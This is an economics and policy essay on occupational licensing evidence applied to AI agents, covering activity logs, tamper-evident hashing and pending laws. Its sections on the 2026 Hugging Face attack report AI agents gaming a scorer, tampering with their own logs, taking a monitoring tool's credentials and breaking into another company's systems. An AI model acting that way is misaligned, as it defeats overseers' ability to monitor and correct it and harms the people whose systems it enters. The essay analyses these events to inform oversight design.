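Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, argued that a minimum standard can restore trade in a market that would otherwise fail because buyers can't see quality. Akerlof's used-car model can illustrate this, though the numbers here are not Leland's. In the model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, buyers value a car at 1.5 times its quality, and nothing sells. Suppose inspectors ban all cars below quality m. At a price p, the cars for sale range from m to p, so their average quality is (m + p)/2 and buyers will pay up to 0.75(m + p). This is at least p as long as p is no more than 3m. With m at 0.5, the price settles at 1.5 and half of all cars sell. With m at two-thirds, the price reaches 2 and every car that meets the standard sells. Trade then produces about 89% of the benefit it would produce if buyers knew the quality of each car.

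A higher minimum standard reduces the benefit. If m is 1.5, only the best quarter of the cars qualify, and the benefit drops to 44% of the maximum because the ban now stops sales that would have benefited both sides. The best minimum depends on how bad the worst service is. Where bad service is worse than none, as with an agent that pays forged invoices, buyers lose nothing from a ban.

Unlike a car, whose quality is fixed when it reaches the market, a plumber can improve by training. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, studied the decision to train. If customers can't tell a trained plumber from an untrained one, training may not pay, and too few plumbers will train. A license that requires training makes it worthwhile by keeping out cheaper, untrained competitors. But Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues point out in *Consumer Protection in an Online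 World* (2020) that some customers in Shapiro's model gain at the expense of others, who face higher prices. If agents needed a similar license, a bakery that wants one only to type invoices into a ledger would be paying for fraud training it doesn't need.

### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman devoted a chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) to licensing. The Hoover Institution's *The Licensing Racket, And How To Fix It* (2026) summarizes his argument that licensing reduces supply, limits competition and raises prices, so that people already in the trade gain and the public loses.

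In the car model, if the owners of the best cars write the rules, they will want a minimum quality far above the one that serves the market. With the minimum at two-thirds, the owner of a car of quality 2 sells it for exactly what it is worth to that owner. With the minimum at 1.5, buyers competing for the few remaining cars would pay up to 2.625.

American medicine fits this account fairly well. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quotes figures from Gottlieb and Nicholson's article in that journal. Between 1980 and 2025, the US population grew by 50% and the population over 64 by 140%, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. There were 2.3 applicants per place in 2025. These figures are better evidence of scarcity than of who caused it, because licensing boards don't decide alone how many doctors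 a country trains.

Self-interest probably explains only part of why licensing laws pass. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) found in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* that professional associations made licensing laws more likely, but that public interests also played a part. Laws backed for selfish reasons can also have good effects. Doctors who competed with midwives campaigned for the midwife laws, and those laws provide the best evidence for licensing.

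### Buyers who go without

In theory, licensing can leave customers better or worse served, depending on what they do when the licensed service becomes scarce or expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that 8 in 1,000 mothers die in childbirth with an untrained attendant, 6 with a licensed one and 14 with nobody to help. If all the women who used untrained attendants switch to licensed ones, the law saves two lives per 1,000 births. If a share s of them can't find or afford a licensed attendant and give birth alone, the death rate per 1,000 becomes 6(1 − s) + 14s. Once s exceeds 25%, that rate is above the original 8, even though every licensed attendant is better than the untrained one she replaced.

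Quality can also fall among license holders. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) lists several ways this could happen. Busy practitioners may spend less time with each customer or settle where they want to live rather than where people need them, and with fewer competitors they may not try as hard.

Licensing appears to reduce supply substantially. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* estimates that it cuts entry into an occupation by 24%, with fees among the main causes. Fees mostly screen for ability to pay. Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing* puts the rise in prices at 3–13%. Blair and Fisher (2023) found that when a state licensed a task, professionals on a home-services platform accepted a smaller share of customers' requests for it. Experts had predicted a larger share.

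### Midwives, 1900–1940

At the start of the twentieth century, midwives attended roughly half of American births, usually at home, and only eight states required them to have a license. Over the next four decades, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns introduced the requirement. Anderson and colleagues compared changes in maternal deaths in states that adopted licensing with changes over the same years in states that had not. This controls for lasting differences between states and for nationwide improvements. They also controlled for cleaner water and milk, using typhoid deaths as a proxy for water quality and deaths from tuberculosis outside the lungs as a proxy for milk quality.

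Anderson and colleagues found that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%. About 700 mothers died per 100,000 live births in the early decades of the twentieth century, so this meant around 50 fewer deaths per 100,000. Infant deaths may also have fallen modestly. Growing knowledge of hygiene in the states with midwife laws does not seem to explain the drop in maternal deaths. It should also have reduced other deaths from infection, but the results for tetanus and for sepsis unrelated to childbirth did not support this.

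The effect is surprisingly large, given how many mothers never saw a midwife. If midwives' clients died at the average rate and the whole improvement came from their births, a 7.5% fall in the overall death rate would require a 15% fall among those clients when midwives attended half of births, and a 30% fall when they attended a quarter. By 1935 they attended only 11–13%. A large drop is still plausible because the leading cause of death was puerperal fever, an infection of the reproductive tract that attendants often carried on their hands and clothes. Women switching from midwives to doctors probably doesn't explain the drop, since studies from the time found higher death rates with doctors than with trained midwives, partly because doctors came straight from patients with infectious diseases.

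Licensing requirements varied widely between states. California, Washington and Wisconsin required a midwife to graduate from a recognized school and pass a state exam. Mississippi had no exam, and officials judged an applicant's character, cleanliness and intelligence. North Carolina did not require a license until 1935, but before then it required midwives to wash their hands before touching a patient. The 7–8% is an average over very different licenses, and it does not show how much a hand-washing rule alone could have achieved.

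### Home repairs on a platform

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studies a large American website where customers post a job, such as painting a house, and professionals reply with a price. Customers see each bidder's reviews, and a badge if the site has checked the bidder's license. The 2020 working paper used data from more than a million requests.

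Professionals uploaded proof of their license, and the site took about six days to verify it and display a badge. The delays were close to random, and the professionals were licensed throughout, so comparing their chances of being hired before and after the badge appeared shows how customers responded to it. The badge made no detectable difference, but a first review raised a professional's chance of being hired immediately.

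Customers seem to give licensing little weight when they choose whom to hire. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought home improvements, fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Although 61% were sure that the person they hired was licensed, most of those had found out only when they signed the contract, so customers who ignored the badge probably hadn't simply assumed that everyone had a license.

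This shows that customers pay little attention to licenses, but licensing laws could still protect them, just as food inspections protect diners who never think about inspections. So Farronato and colleagues also compared states and trades with stricter and looser rules, controlling for job details such as the size of the house. Stricter rules were associated with fewer bids per job and higher prices, but not with better reviews or a greater chance that customers would use the site again.

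In the published version, Farronato and colleagues found some evidence that customers treat licenses and reviews as substitutes. This matters for designing agent licenses because, if it is true, a license is worth most to a newcomer with no reviews and becomes less valuable as the newcomer builds a track record.

### Uber drivers

*Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compares licensed and unlicensed drivers in two places. New York City requires its Uber drivers to hold an occupational license and New Jersey does not, but drivers from both can pick up passengers in New Jersey. Houston required a license until May 2017, when a Texas law overrode the city's rule. Uber's app has typically sent a passenger the nearest driver, licensed or not, so chance largely decided which kind the passenger got. The study measured quality by passengers' star ratings and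 by telematics, meaning data on how the car moved, such as how often the driver braked hard.

They found no consistent evidence that licensing improved either. In Houston, drivers who joined after the license requirement ended had results indistinguishable from those of drivers who already had a license, although the two groups differed markedly in age and experience.

Earlier versions of this research had more mixed results. Hicks's 2022 dissertation, *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*, analyzed about 1.46 million trips in New Jersey. Drivers with a New York license, which cost at least $2,000 and required a 24-hour course, got lower ratings than unlicensed drivers but braked and accelerated hard less often. In an early draft by Hall and colleagues, licensed drivers' ratings were about 0.05 stars lower, against an average of nearly 4.8 for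 unlicensed drivers, and their share of hard braking was 0.4 percentage points lower, against about 7%. The draft's closing discussion reports more hard braking by licensed drivers, but its tables and the dissertation both show less.

The results were reversed in Houston, where licensed drivers had higher ratings but braked hard more often across some 164,000 trips. The U.S. Department of Labor rated the causal evidence in both cases as low because differences between the drivers could explain the results. In Houston, the gap in experience between the two groups was too large to adjust for properly.

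Licensing therefore had no consistent effect across the two places. In both, the better-rated group drove more roughly, though two cases are too few to support a general conclusion. Passengers may well like drivers who get them to the airport quickly, in which case a study that relied on star ratings alone would have ranked the safer drivers lower both times.

The early draft also slightly supports Shapiro. Seattle and Tacoma required new drivers to take a four-hour online defensive driving course within 60 days. Drivers who had completed it were less likely to have a safety incident than drivers in Portland and got somewhat better ratings, though their braking did not clearly improve. The estimates were preliminary, but a short course on a specific danger is much cheaper than a New York license.

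### Teachers, and studies of many occupations

The evidence on teacher licensing is more mixed. *Occupational Licensing and Quality* (Larsen 2015) measured the effects of licensing by students' test scores. According to Farronato and colleagues' summary of the study, stricter requirements brought some gains, mainly in high-income areas. This resembles Shapiro's prediction that a standard benefits some people and leaves others worse off, but the mechanism must be different because parents don't pay public school teachers directly. Well-off districts may attract the better teachers when fewer are available.

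In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2019) inferred the value of licensing from what workers and customers did, rather than from ratings or test scores. Licensing reduced employment, which suggests that customers did not think the work had improved enough to justify its higher price. They did seem to value licensed work more, but only enough to offset about 80% of the price increase. Overall, Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing an occupation reduced its surplus, the combined benefit to workers and customers, by about 12%. The higher value customers placed on licensed work is hard to reconcile with the home-repair site, where customers ignored the badges. Perhaps customers trust a trade more when the law covers everyone in it, even if they don't check individual licenses.

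Their estimate of a 12% loss applies to occupations that some states license and others don't. According to figures in the early Uber draft, more than 1,100 occupations need a license in at least one state, but fewer than 60 need one in all 50. States can be compared only where their rules differ, and licensing likely does the least good in those occupations. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about licensing surgeons, who need a license in every state.

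The broadest recent study, *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026), covers 38 occupations and 15 million business establishments. It found that licensed industries had fewer establishments per person, less self-employment and more employees per business. Licensing was not generally associated with better consumer ratings, and was sometimes associated with worse ones. These are correlations, and the study had nothing like Uber's dispatch system to make the groups comparable.

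*Freeing Workers to Work* (Miron, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for removing licenses on the grounds that existing evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. It cites Janna Johnson's survey of the field, *Occupational Licensing in the United States* (2026), for this statement about the evidence. The lack of evidence supports removing licenses only if the studies could have detected a benefit, which is doubtful given how they measured quality.

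The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 studies, with the measure each one used and what it found. The institute campaigns against licensing, so its selection may be biased against it. The table groups the studies by measure.

| Measure of quality | Studies | Positive | No effect | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer ratings or satisfaction | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Complaints or disciplinary actions | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
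| Students' results | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths, health or malpractice | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other, such as promotions or foreclosures | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Three of the six studies based on complaints or discipline found a benefit from licensing, but none of the three based on ratings did. All three positive studies concern real estate, where something a bad agent hid may come to light only after the sale. These are very few studies, and complaint counts also depend on how licensing boards treat complaints. Poor measures can't fully explain the lack of clear benefits, though, because only the midwife study was clearly positive among the six that used deaths, health or malpractice.

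### What ratings miss

Customers can rate only what they notice. A homeowner knows whether the electrician was punctual and the lights work, but not whether a hidden joint will overheat in three years. The bakery's owner can see that the bookkeeping agent paid the flour mill on time, but not that it stored the bank password in a file anyone could open. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their measures probably miss long-term dangers and harm to third parties, and that even their large sample might not reveal very rare but serious mistakes.

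An average rating can almost completely hide such mistakes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one unlicensed job in 10,000 ends in a disaster costing $500,000, and licensing halves that rate. The license then prevents $25 of harm per job, which could easily justify a higher price. But if every victim gives one star and everyone else gives five, licensing raises the average rating by only 0.0002 stars. The rating gap between licensed and unlicensed drivers in New Jersey was more than 200 times as large, and even that was too small to matter to most passengers.

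Ratings are also bunched at the top. Nearly 86% of rated Uber trips in the United States between 2012 and early 2017 got five stars, and fewer than 2% got one star. This leaves little room for a better driver to stand out, even if no one manipulates the scores.

Comparisons of ratings between states are also weak because people judge a haircut against the ones they are used to. If a license improved every barber in Connecticut by the same amount, customers there might come to expect more and give the same four stars as before. Customers may also mark down a good haircut because it was expensive, so a strict license could lower ratings by raising prices, even if quality stayed the same or improved. These are reasons to be cautious about the Institute for Justice's results. Two of its nine comparisons favored places with lighter rules, and the other seven showed no difference. Both of those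 two were between cosmetologists in New York and those in stricter neighboring states.

### Platforms were already governing the unlicensed

An "unlicensed" Uber driver had still passed a state driving test, and Uber had run a background check before the driver's first trip. The app then tracked the car, and passengers rated the driver. The home-repair site was less involved, since customers paid professionals elsewhere, but it published reviews. These studies mostly measure what a government license adds to a platform's own controls, and it seems to add very little.

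The Texas law that ended Houston's licensing of ride-hailing drivers moved the license from the driver to the company, though it is often called deregulation. Government Technology reported that ride-hailing companies still had to hold a state permit, pay $5,000 a year and perform criminal background checks on their drivers. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, no such company may operate without the permit. The new drivers' good performance is therefore evidence that a license for the company can replace a license for each driver, but not that drivers would do as well with neither.

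As Farronato and colleagues note, Friedman and Shapiro both argued that a good feedback system could replace licensing by making it less important to screen people beforehand. The modern results suggest that they were right about services whose quality customers can judge. But we can't infer much from these results about an agent that the bakery downloads from a stranger's website, with no platform to screen, watch or remove it.

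Midwives before licensing were closer to that situation. Their market was wholly unregulated in most states, and a woman choosing a midwife had no ratings to consult. One attendant had sole responsibility for each birth, so researchers could link her work to the result, and they could count deaths without relying on anyone's opinion. Cleanliness was a known and cheap way to reduce the danger. A modern study of whether an electrician needs 8,000 hours of training instead of 6,000 has none of these advantages. Even if it finds no effect, a first basic standard might still be worth having.

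### Which findings apply to software

Most AI agents are closer to the midwives of 1900 in one respect, since few developers report any outside safety evaluation. A simple first requirement could therefore do more good than the modern studies suggest, if it targets a known danger with a known remedy. For a bookkeeping agent, the equivalent of hand-washing might be confirming any change in a supplier's bank details through a second channel. Like North Carolina's rule, though, this requirement could apply to everyone without a licensing system. Licensing would add the power to keep out providers who ignore it.

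Licensing is less likely to cause a shortage of AI agents than of human workers. A midwife can attend only so many births, so excluding some midwives leaves some women without help. An approved agent can be copied as many times as there are computers to run it, so rejecting other agents need not leave anyone without one. The likelier harm is market concentration, which Stanford HAI warned of. Plemmons and colleagues found fewer and larger businesses in licensed industries, and that finding may be a better guide to this risk than the 24% fall in entry. But small customers with unusual needs could still lose the only agent that served them.

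A licensing rule would also reach most AI agents sooner than it reaches most workers. When a state introduces a license, it usually exempts existing workers from the new standard, a practice known as grandfathering. The early Uber draft notes that it can take many years for better-trained entrants to outnumber them. Studies that cover only a few years could miss part of the benefit. Software turns over much faster, so an exemption for agents already on sale, but not for their later versions, would matter little within a year.

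Rules change far more slowly. States almost never repeal a license once they adopt it, according to CLEAR's notice. A pointless exam for barbers wastes the same few months of training every year, but one for agents could become harmful, because providers would keep tuning their software to dangers that had disappeared. An expiry date, like the one in Delaware's trial, is a sensible precaution that few occupational licenses have.

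The finding that customers ignored the license badge may be the least likely to apply to AI agents. A homeowner comparing painters has limited patience, but if banks acted as gatekeepers for agents, the protection would not depend on customers noticing anything.

Governments could find out whether such a license reduced harm only if they had the right data. The midwife study was possible because the Census Bureau had published causes of death by state every year, and the Uber studies could compare braking because the app had recorded it. For most AI agents, there is no comparable public count of how often they pay forged invoices or leak files. A regulator that introduced a license next year would have no baseline to judge it against unless someone started keeping records first.

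## Logging what agents do

Logs can supply that baseline, and recording what software does is much easier than recording what a midwife did. Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* that developers can build agents to log their own activity in detail as they work. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early paper by Alan Chan and colleagues on how to use such records, assessed three measures: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Identifiers extend the older idea of watermarks, which mark text or images as made by AI, to everything an agent does, including its use of other companies' software.

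### What a useful log contains

A log should let an investigator trace a harm back to whoever could have prevented it, so it needs to contain more than a list of actions.

Logging has to start with an identifier for each running agent, linked to a person or company that a court can reach. A model name or product number isn't specific enough, because many products share one model and a provider may run 500 copies of an agent at once. Any copy may also start other agents to share the work. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who describe proposals from a workshop on infrastructure for agents, argue that an identity system must record which agents started which others and what each had authority to do.

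The log also needs the instruction in the principal's own words. If the agent misunderstood the bakery's owner, its summary would repeat the misunderstanding. The log needs the permissions in force at the time, too. Without them, nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or the owner granted too much.

The log then lists each action with its time and result. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, guidance from the industry foundation AAIF, recommends recording both what the agent requested and what followed, because an agent can request something that never happens. It also recommends recording which versions of the model and the agent's policy were active.

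### Tracing a bad payment

Suppose the bakery's agent pays $1,840 to a fraudster posing as the flour mill. The log opens with the agent's number, the names of the provider and the bakery, and the software version, 4.2, which the provider installed the night before. The owner had told the agent to pay supplier invoices that match an order. The agent had permission to pay up to $2,000 to any account the bakery had paid before, and had to ask the owner about any other account.

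| Time | What the agent requested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02:11 | Open new e-mail | Found an invoice for $1,840 in the mill's name |
| 9:02:13 | Match the invoice to an order | Found an order for the same amount |
| 9:02:14 | Compare the bank account with the mill's usual one | No response from the supplier database |
| 9:02:19 | Mark the account check as complete | Marked complete |
| 9:02:20 | Pay $1,840 to the account on the invoice | Bank accepted the payment |

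Three weeks later, the real mill asks for its money. An investigator traces the payment back through the agent's logs. The account number came from the invoice, so comparing it with the mill's usual account should have revealed the mismatch. But the database didn't respond, and the agent marked the check as complete anyway. Older logs show that version 4.1 stopped and prompted the owner whenever this happened, so the provider's update had removed the safeguard. The provider can search its other customers' logs for the same sequence and find payments that nobody has complained about yet.

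With a slightly less detailed log, the investigator might have reached the wrong conclusion. If the log listed only requests, it would look as if the agent had compared the accounts, and suspicion might fall on whoever maintained the supplier database. If it left out the permissions, the provider could argue that the owner had allowed payments to anyone. Even the full log doesn't identify the fraudster, so the investigator also needs the bank's record of who opened the account.

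Logs are often weakest at recording what the humans did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs focus on inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confused delegation or poor oversight. Suppose the agent had asked the owner about the account and the owner had tapped "approve". A typical log would record the tap but not whether the screen had warned that the account was new.

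### Making changes detectable

The provider usually keeps the log because its software produces it. Here, the provider also has the most to lose from the third line, and could change "no response" to "accounts match" before anyone asked to see the log.

A standard remedy uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second text with the same one. The software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

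hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

An edit to the third entry therefore changes the third, fourth and fifth fingerprints. Suppose the provider sends the latest fingerprint to the bakery every evening. The provider can still rewrite the log, but the new version won't produce the fingerprint the bakery holds. An outside company could store the fingerprints instead, without learning anything about the bakery's business.

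This protects the log only once a fingerprint has left the provider. It doesn't expose an entry that was false from the start or an action that was never logged, so an agent's own account should not be the only record. The bank's computers can also log the agent's requests, and an investigator can compare the two records.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents behind the July 2026 attack ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. According to METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, the agents had found a way to answer a test without solving its problems as intended, and were trying to get an automated scorer to accept the answers. OpenAI's agents also obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks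 before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). A log is safest on a system that the agent cannot reach, run by people who don't depend on the agent's provider.

### Who may read the log

A full log of the bakery's agent would contain suppliers' prices, the owner's private emails, and perhaps an employee's sick note that the agent opened while looking for invoices. Chan and colleagues outline versions of each measure that differ in how intrusive they are and how much they reveal, and discuss how the measures could affect privacy and the concentration of power.

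Logging can be less intrusive if the log holds an e-mail's fingerprint instead of its text. If a dispute arises, the bakery produces the e-mail and the investigator checks that it matches the fingerprint. This works only if the bakery has kept the e-mail.

Hadfield and colleagues describe a plan that would hide the principal's identity in ordinary dealings. A third-party registry would give the agent a separate pseudonym for each business it deals with. A wholesaler could confirm that a person is responsible for the agent without learning who, much as other drivers can see from a license plate that a car has a registered owner. Because the pseudonyms differ, two wholesalers couldn't combine their records to work out everything the bakery buys. A neutral party would hold the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process, after an agent had caused harm. Businesses could decide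 how much to check, which would keep small purchases quick but also let a careless seller skip identity checks altogether.

A recording rule can also lead to far more surveillance than it requires. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes how the US government ordered trucking companies to install devices that log working hours, and how companies then used those devices as the basis for wider monitoring of drivers. A company that has to log its agents could likewise end up reading every instruction its employees give them. Hadfield and colleagues recommend collecting little data and setting clear rules on who may use it and for what. This is easier to do before companies have built products around the data.

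### What companies and governments have adopted

These ideas have advanced further in proposals than in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarizes a workshop at which lawyers, former officials and engineers warned of a "traceability crisis". Current login and logging systems are designed on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action, and the participants thought that companies had adopted the available fixes unevenly. In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues still called the work on protocols and standards early-stage. They reported that some technical standards already exist, and others are being developed, for proving whom an agent acts for, limiting and revoking its authority, and keeping durable records. But a standard helps only when agents use it, and many shopping agents work through ordinary web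 pages, where nothing requires them to identify themselves.

The EU AI Act requires logging, though the requirement doesn't apply yet. Under *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and monitor it after sale. The article specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to decide what to record based on the system's purpose.

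Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text of the act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. AAIF notes that businesses using the system generally have the same duty. Six months is short for bookkeeping. If the bakery's accountant reviews supplier accounts once a year, the provider may have deleted the logs by the time the accountant discovers a fraud committed in January.

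An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed these duties, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems with certain sensitive uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Skadden's *European Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples of the sensitive uses, and lifts, toys and vehicles as examples of the regulated products.

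The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* confirms that the act covers agents, but the extra duties apply only to agents that count as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants probably would. Paying invoices doesn't resemble any of the listed examples, so the bakery's agent probably isn't high-risk. Even after 2027, its provider might have no duty under the act to keep the log used to trace the bad payment.

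In the United States, Warner's AI AGENT Act would require providers to keep records, and a newer House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, covers logging in more detail. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on September 9, 2026, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for organizations that deploy agents. Axios reported that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all the agents on an organization's systems.

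The inventory matters because a company can't read the log of an agent it doesn't know it has. Employees switch agents on without telling anyone, and vendors embed them in other software. The standards would also cover how to verify who built and operates an agent without relying on the vendor's word, and how to cut off its access. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) quotes Gottheimer saying the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent". The bill would be closer to a license plate, which Gottheimer also mentions, because no agent would have to pass a test.

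The bill's standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though federal agencies and their contractors would have to follow them when buying and using agents. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security products and would probably gain customers from it. Like Warner's bill, it will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it.

### Does being recorded change conduct?

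A log deters a provider only if somebody is likely to read it. Suppose a provider saves $50,000 a month by dropping its check for duplicate invoices, and anyone who reads a month's log has a 90% chance of noticing. If somebody reads one month's log in twenty, the provider must lose more than about $1.1 million when caught for cheating to be unprofitable. If somebody reads half of the same logs, a loss of about $111,000 is enough.

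American trucking provides evidence about logging. The law limits truckers' working hours, and drivers once recorded them in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since December 18, 2017, nearly all trucks have needed an electronic logging device. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

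Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether requiring electronic logging devices in trucks worked. They compared small carriers, most of which installed the devices only when they had to, with eight large carriers that had used them for years. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Single-truck carriers' violations of the hours rules fell by 43%, but their violations for speeding, following too closely and other unsafe driving rose by 26%. Small carriers' crashes did not fall and may have increased.

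Scott and colleagues explain this as "offense displacement", a term from criminology for offenders who switch to an offense that nobody is watching as closely. Most of these drivers earn more by covering more miles, so a driver who can no longer extend the working day can recover some of the income by driving faster. The researchers still found no improvement relative to large carriers after adjusting for growth in freight and in the number of small carriers, either of which could also have raised the crash count. Their data end less than nine months after the rule began, so drivers may have adapted later.

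Both the device and enforcement mattered. In an earlier MH&L News article, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the same researchers reported that inspectors caught independent drivers deliberately breaking the hours rules in 10.6% of inspections before the mandate, 8.0% while enforcement was light and 6.0% after penalties increased. They suspect the rate didn't fall further because inspections are rare and some drivers still think they won't be caught.

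A logging rule for AI agents could likewise shift misconduct to steps that aren't logged. If auditors count how often an agent compares bank details, a provider trying to cut costs may keep that check and drop an unlogged one, such as confirming that the flour arrived. Auditors should therefore count bad payments as well as completed checks, just as the trucking study counted crashes as well as hours.

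Records can also improve conduct by showing people how they have been doing. Uber sent every driver a weekly summary of their telematics data. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) analyzes an experiment in Chicago in which a random group of drivers also got a dashboard with details of individual trips. That group drove slightly better, mainly because the worst tenth of drivers improved, and even they closed only about 6% of the gap between them and other drivers. The effect was stronger in San Francisco and absent in New York. Uber recorded both groups, so the experiment measured the effect of seeing a more detailed record, not of being recorded.

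The same research compared Uber's regular drivers with licensed Chicago taxi drivers who picked up passengers through the app. Both groups had passed background checks, but only the taxi drivers had to take a two-week course and pass a licensing exam. The 2019 draft found that the regular Uber drivers drove better. The published version, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, reports only that the two groups drove comparably, which is still evidence against the need for the course and exam. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of logging, because Uber recorded the taxi drivers too. But only the regular drivers were subject to warnings that could end in removal from the app, and they drove better after a warning.

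For AI agents, the closest equivalent of the driver reading the dashboard is the provider. It can see that a payment followed a database failure and correct the fault in every copy within a day, so feedback could work much better than it did in Chicago. It is less certain how logging would affect an agent's own behavior. If logging were constant, the presence of a log would at least no longer be a sign that a model was being tested. But the agents in the July attack tried to alter the records.

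### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had warnings weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents going online without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

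Somebody read the record in June, but no action followed. A rule fixed in advance might have helped, such as one that halts any agent that acts outside its recorded permissions until a person has established why. But such a rule can also produce many false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 90% of dangerous runs and 1% of harmless ones. A million runs would then produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and staff would soon get used to dismissing them.

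Hugging Face had detailed records too. The intruders left a log of more than 17,000 events, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. At 30 seconds per event, reading it would take one person about 142 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. People will probably need AI to read most large logs, and that AI may share blind spots with the agents it checks.

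The log showed a lot about what the intruders had done but not who they belonged to. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time it disclosed the attack on July 16, but it did not know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only after another internal alert on July 19, and it announced this on July 21. METR and Redwood Research later reconstructed much of the attack, including the agents' reasons for joining in, from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

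Hugging Face learned who was responsible because OpenAI checked its own records and came forward, which a criminal would not have done. Hadfield and colleagues expect some future attacks to be harder to trace, because the operator hides the evidence or because the agents have no human principal. Identifiers are little help against intruders, who won't present them. They work for agents that need something from the other side, as the bakery's agent needs the bank to accept its payments. Tracing an intruder depends more on whether the companies whose computers it runs on know what agents they are hosting and what those agents are connecting to.

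## When reputation keeps a provider honest

A log may prove that the bookkeeping provider removed a safeguard, but proof alone doesn't punish the provider. Customers can do that without a court or inspector by taking their business elsewhere, but this is a punishment only if the provider's reputation was valuable.

### A good name as an asset

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers care only about money, and that customers tell one another everything, so a firm that sells poor work as good loses its customers in the next period. Even under these assumptions, cheating always pays in an ordinary competitive market, because competition pushes the price down to the cost of good work and a firm that loses its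 customers therefore loses no profit. Firms stay honest only if they charge more than good work costs and would forfeit the extra income by cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this extra income to "protection money". The bakery should therefore be wary of a very low price, because a provider that makes no profit from its customers loses none when they leave.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, calculated how large the extra must be. If good work costs c per period, the worst work a firm can get away with costs c₀, and the interest rate per period is r, the price of good work is

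p = c + r(c − c₀).

Suppose careful bookkeeping costs a provider $30 a month for each customer, careless bookkeeping costs $10, and r is 1%. The price is then $30.20, so a careful provider makes a profit of 20 cents a month on each customer. A month of carelessness would save it $20, but it would lose that monthly profit forever afterwards, which is also worth $20 today, so it has no reason to cheat.

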